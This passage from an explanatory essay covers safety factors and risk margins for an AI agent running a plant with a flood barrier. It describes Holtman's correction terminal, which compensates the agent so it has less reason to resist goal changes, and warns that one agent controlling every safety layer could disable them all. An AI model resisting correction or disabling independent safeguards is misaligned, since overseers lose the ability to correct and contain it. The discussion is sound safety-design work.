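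Suppose the highest flood anyone expects is 2 metres, and the owners require a safety factor of 2. The agent builds a barrier 4 metres high, an inspector measures it, and the job is done. Nobody has to know the probability of a 3-metre flood. The margin also covers some mistakes in the theory and the model, because the barrier works whether the extra metre of water comes from a rare storm or from an error in the river survey.

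The drawback of a safety factor is that it doesn't correspond to any particular risk. Water might reach twice the expected height once a century on a river with very variable floods, but once in 100,000 years on a steadier river, so the same factor gives very different protection. Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson, in *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?* (2011), conclude that safety factors and probabilistic design complement each other.

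The owners can apply a margin to the risk limit too. If they could accept a risk of 10 in a million but require the estimate to be below 1 in a million, the true risk can be ten times the estimate and still be within the limit they accept. Mestres and colleagues similarly suggest tightening the constraint on their robots in advance by the size of the possible error. At the plant, three measures leave a risk of 1.11 in a million, so the agent would have to deal with a fourth cause, which would reduce output by another 100 tonnes.

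A margin doesn't protect against a different kind of failure, such as a saboteur opening the gate in the flood barrier. For that, engineers add separate layers of protection that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Holtman applies this approach to AI by adding a terminal through which people can correct the agent's goal. A term in the agent's utility function compensates it for any change, so it has less reason to resist. He doesn't claim that this removes every danger, and expects designers to combine it with other layers.

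An AI in charge of the whole plant makes it harder to keep the layers separate. If the same agent maintains the trip, the generator and the flood barrier, one flaw in the agent can disable all three. The owners would have to keep at least one of them, most likely the trip, out of the agent's reach.
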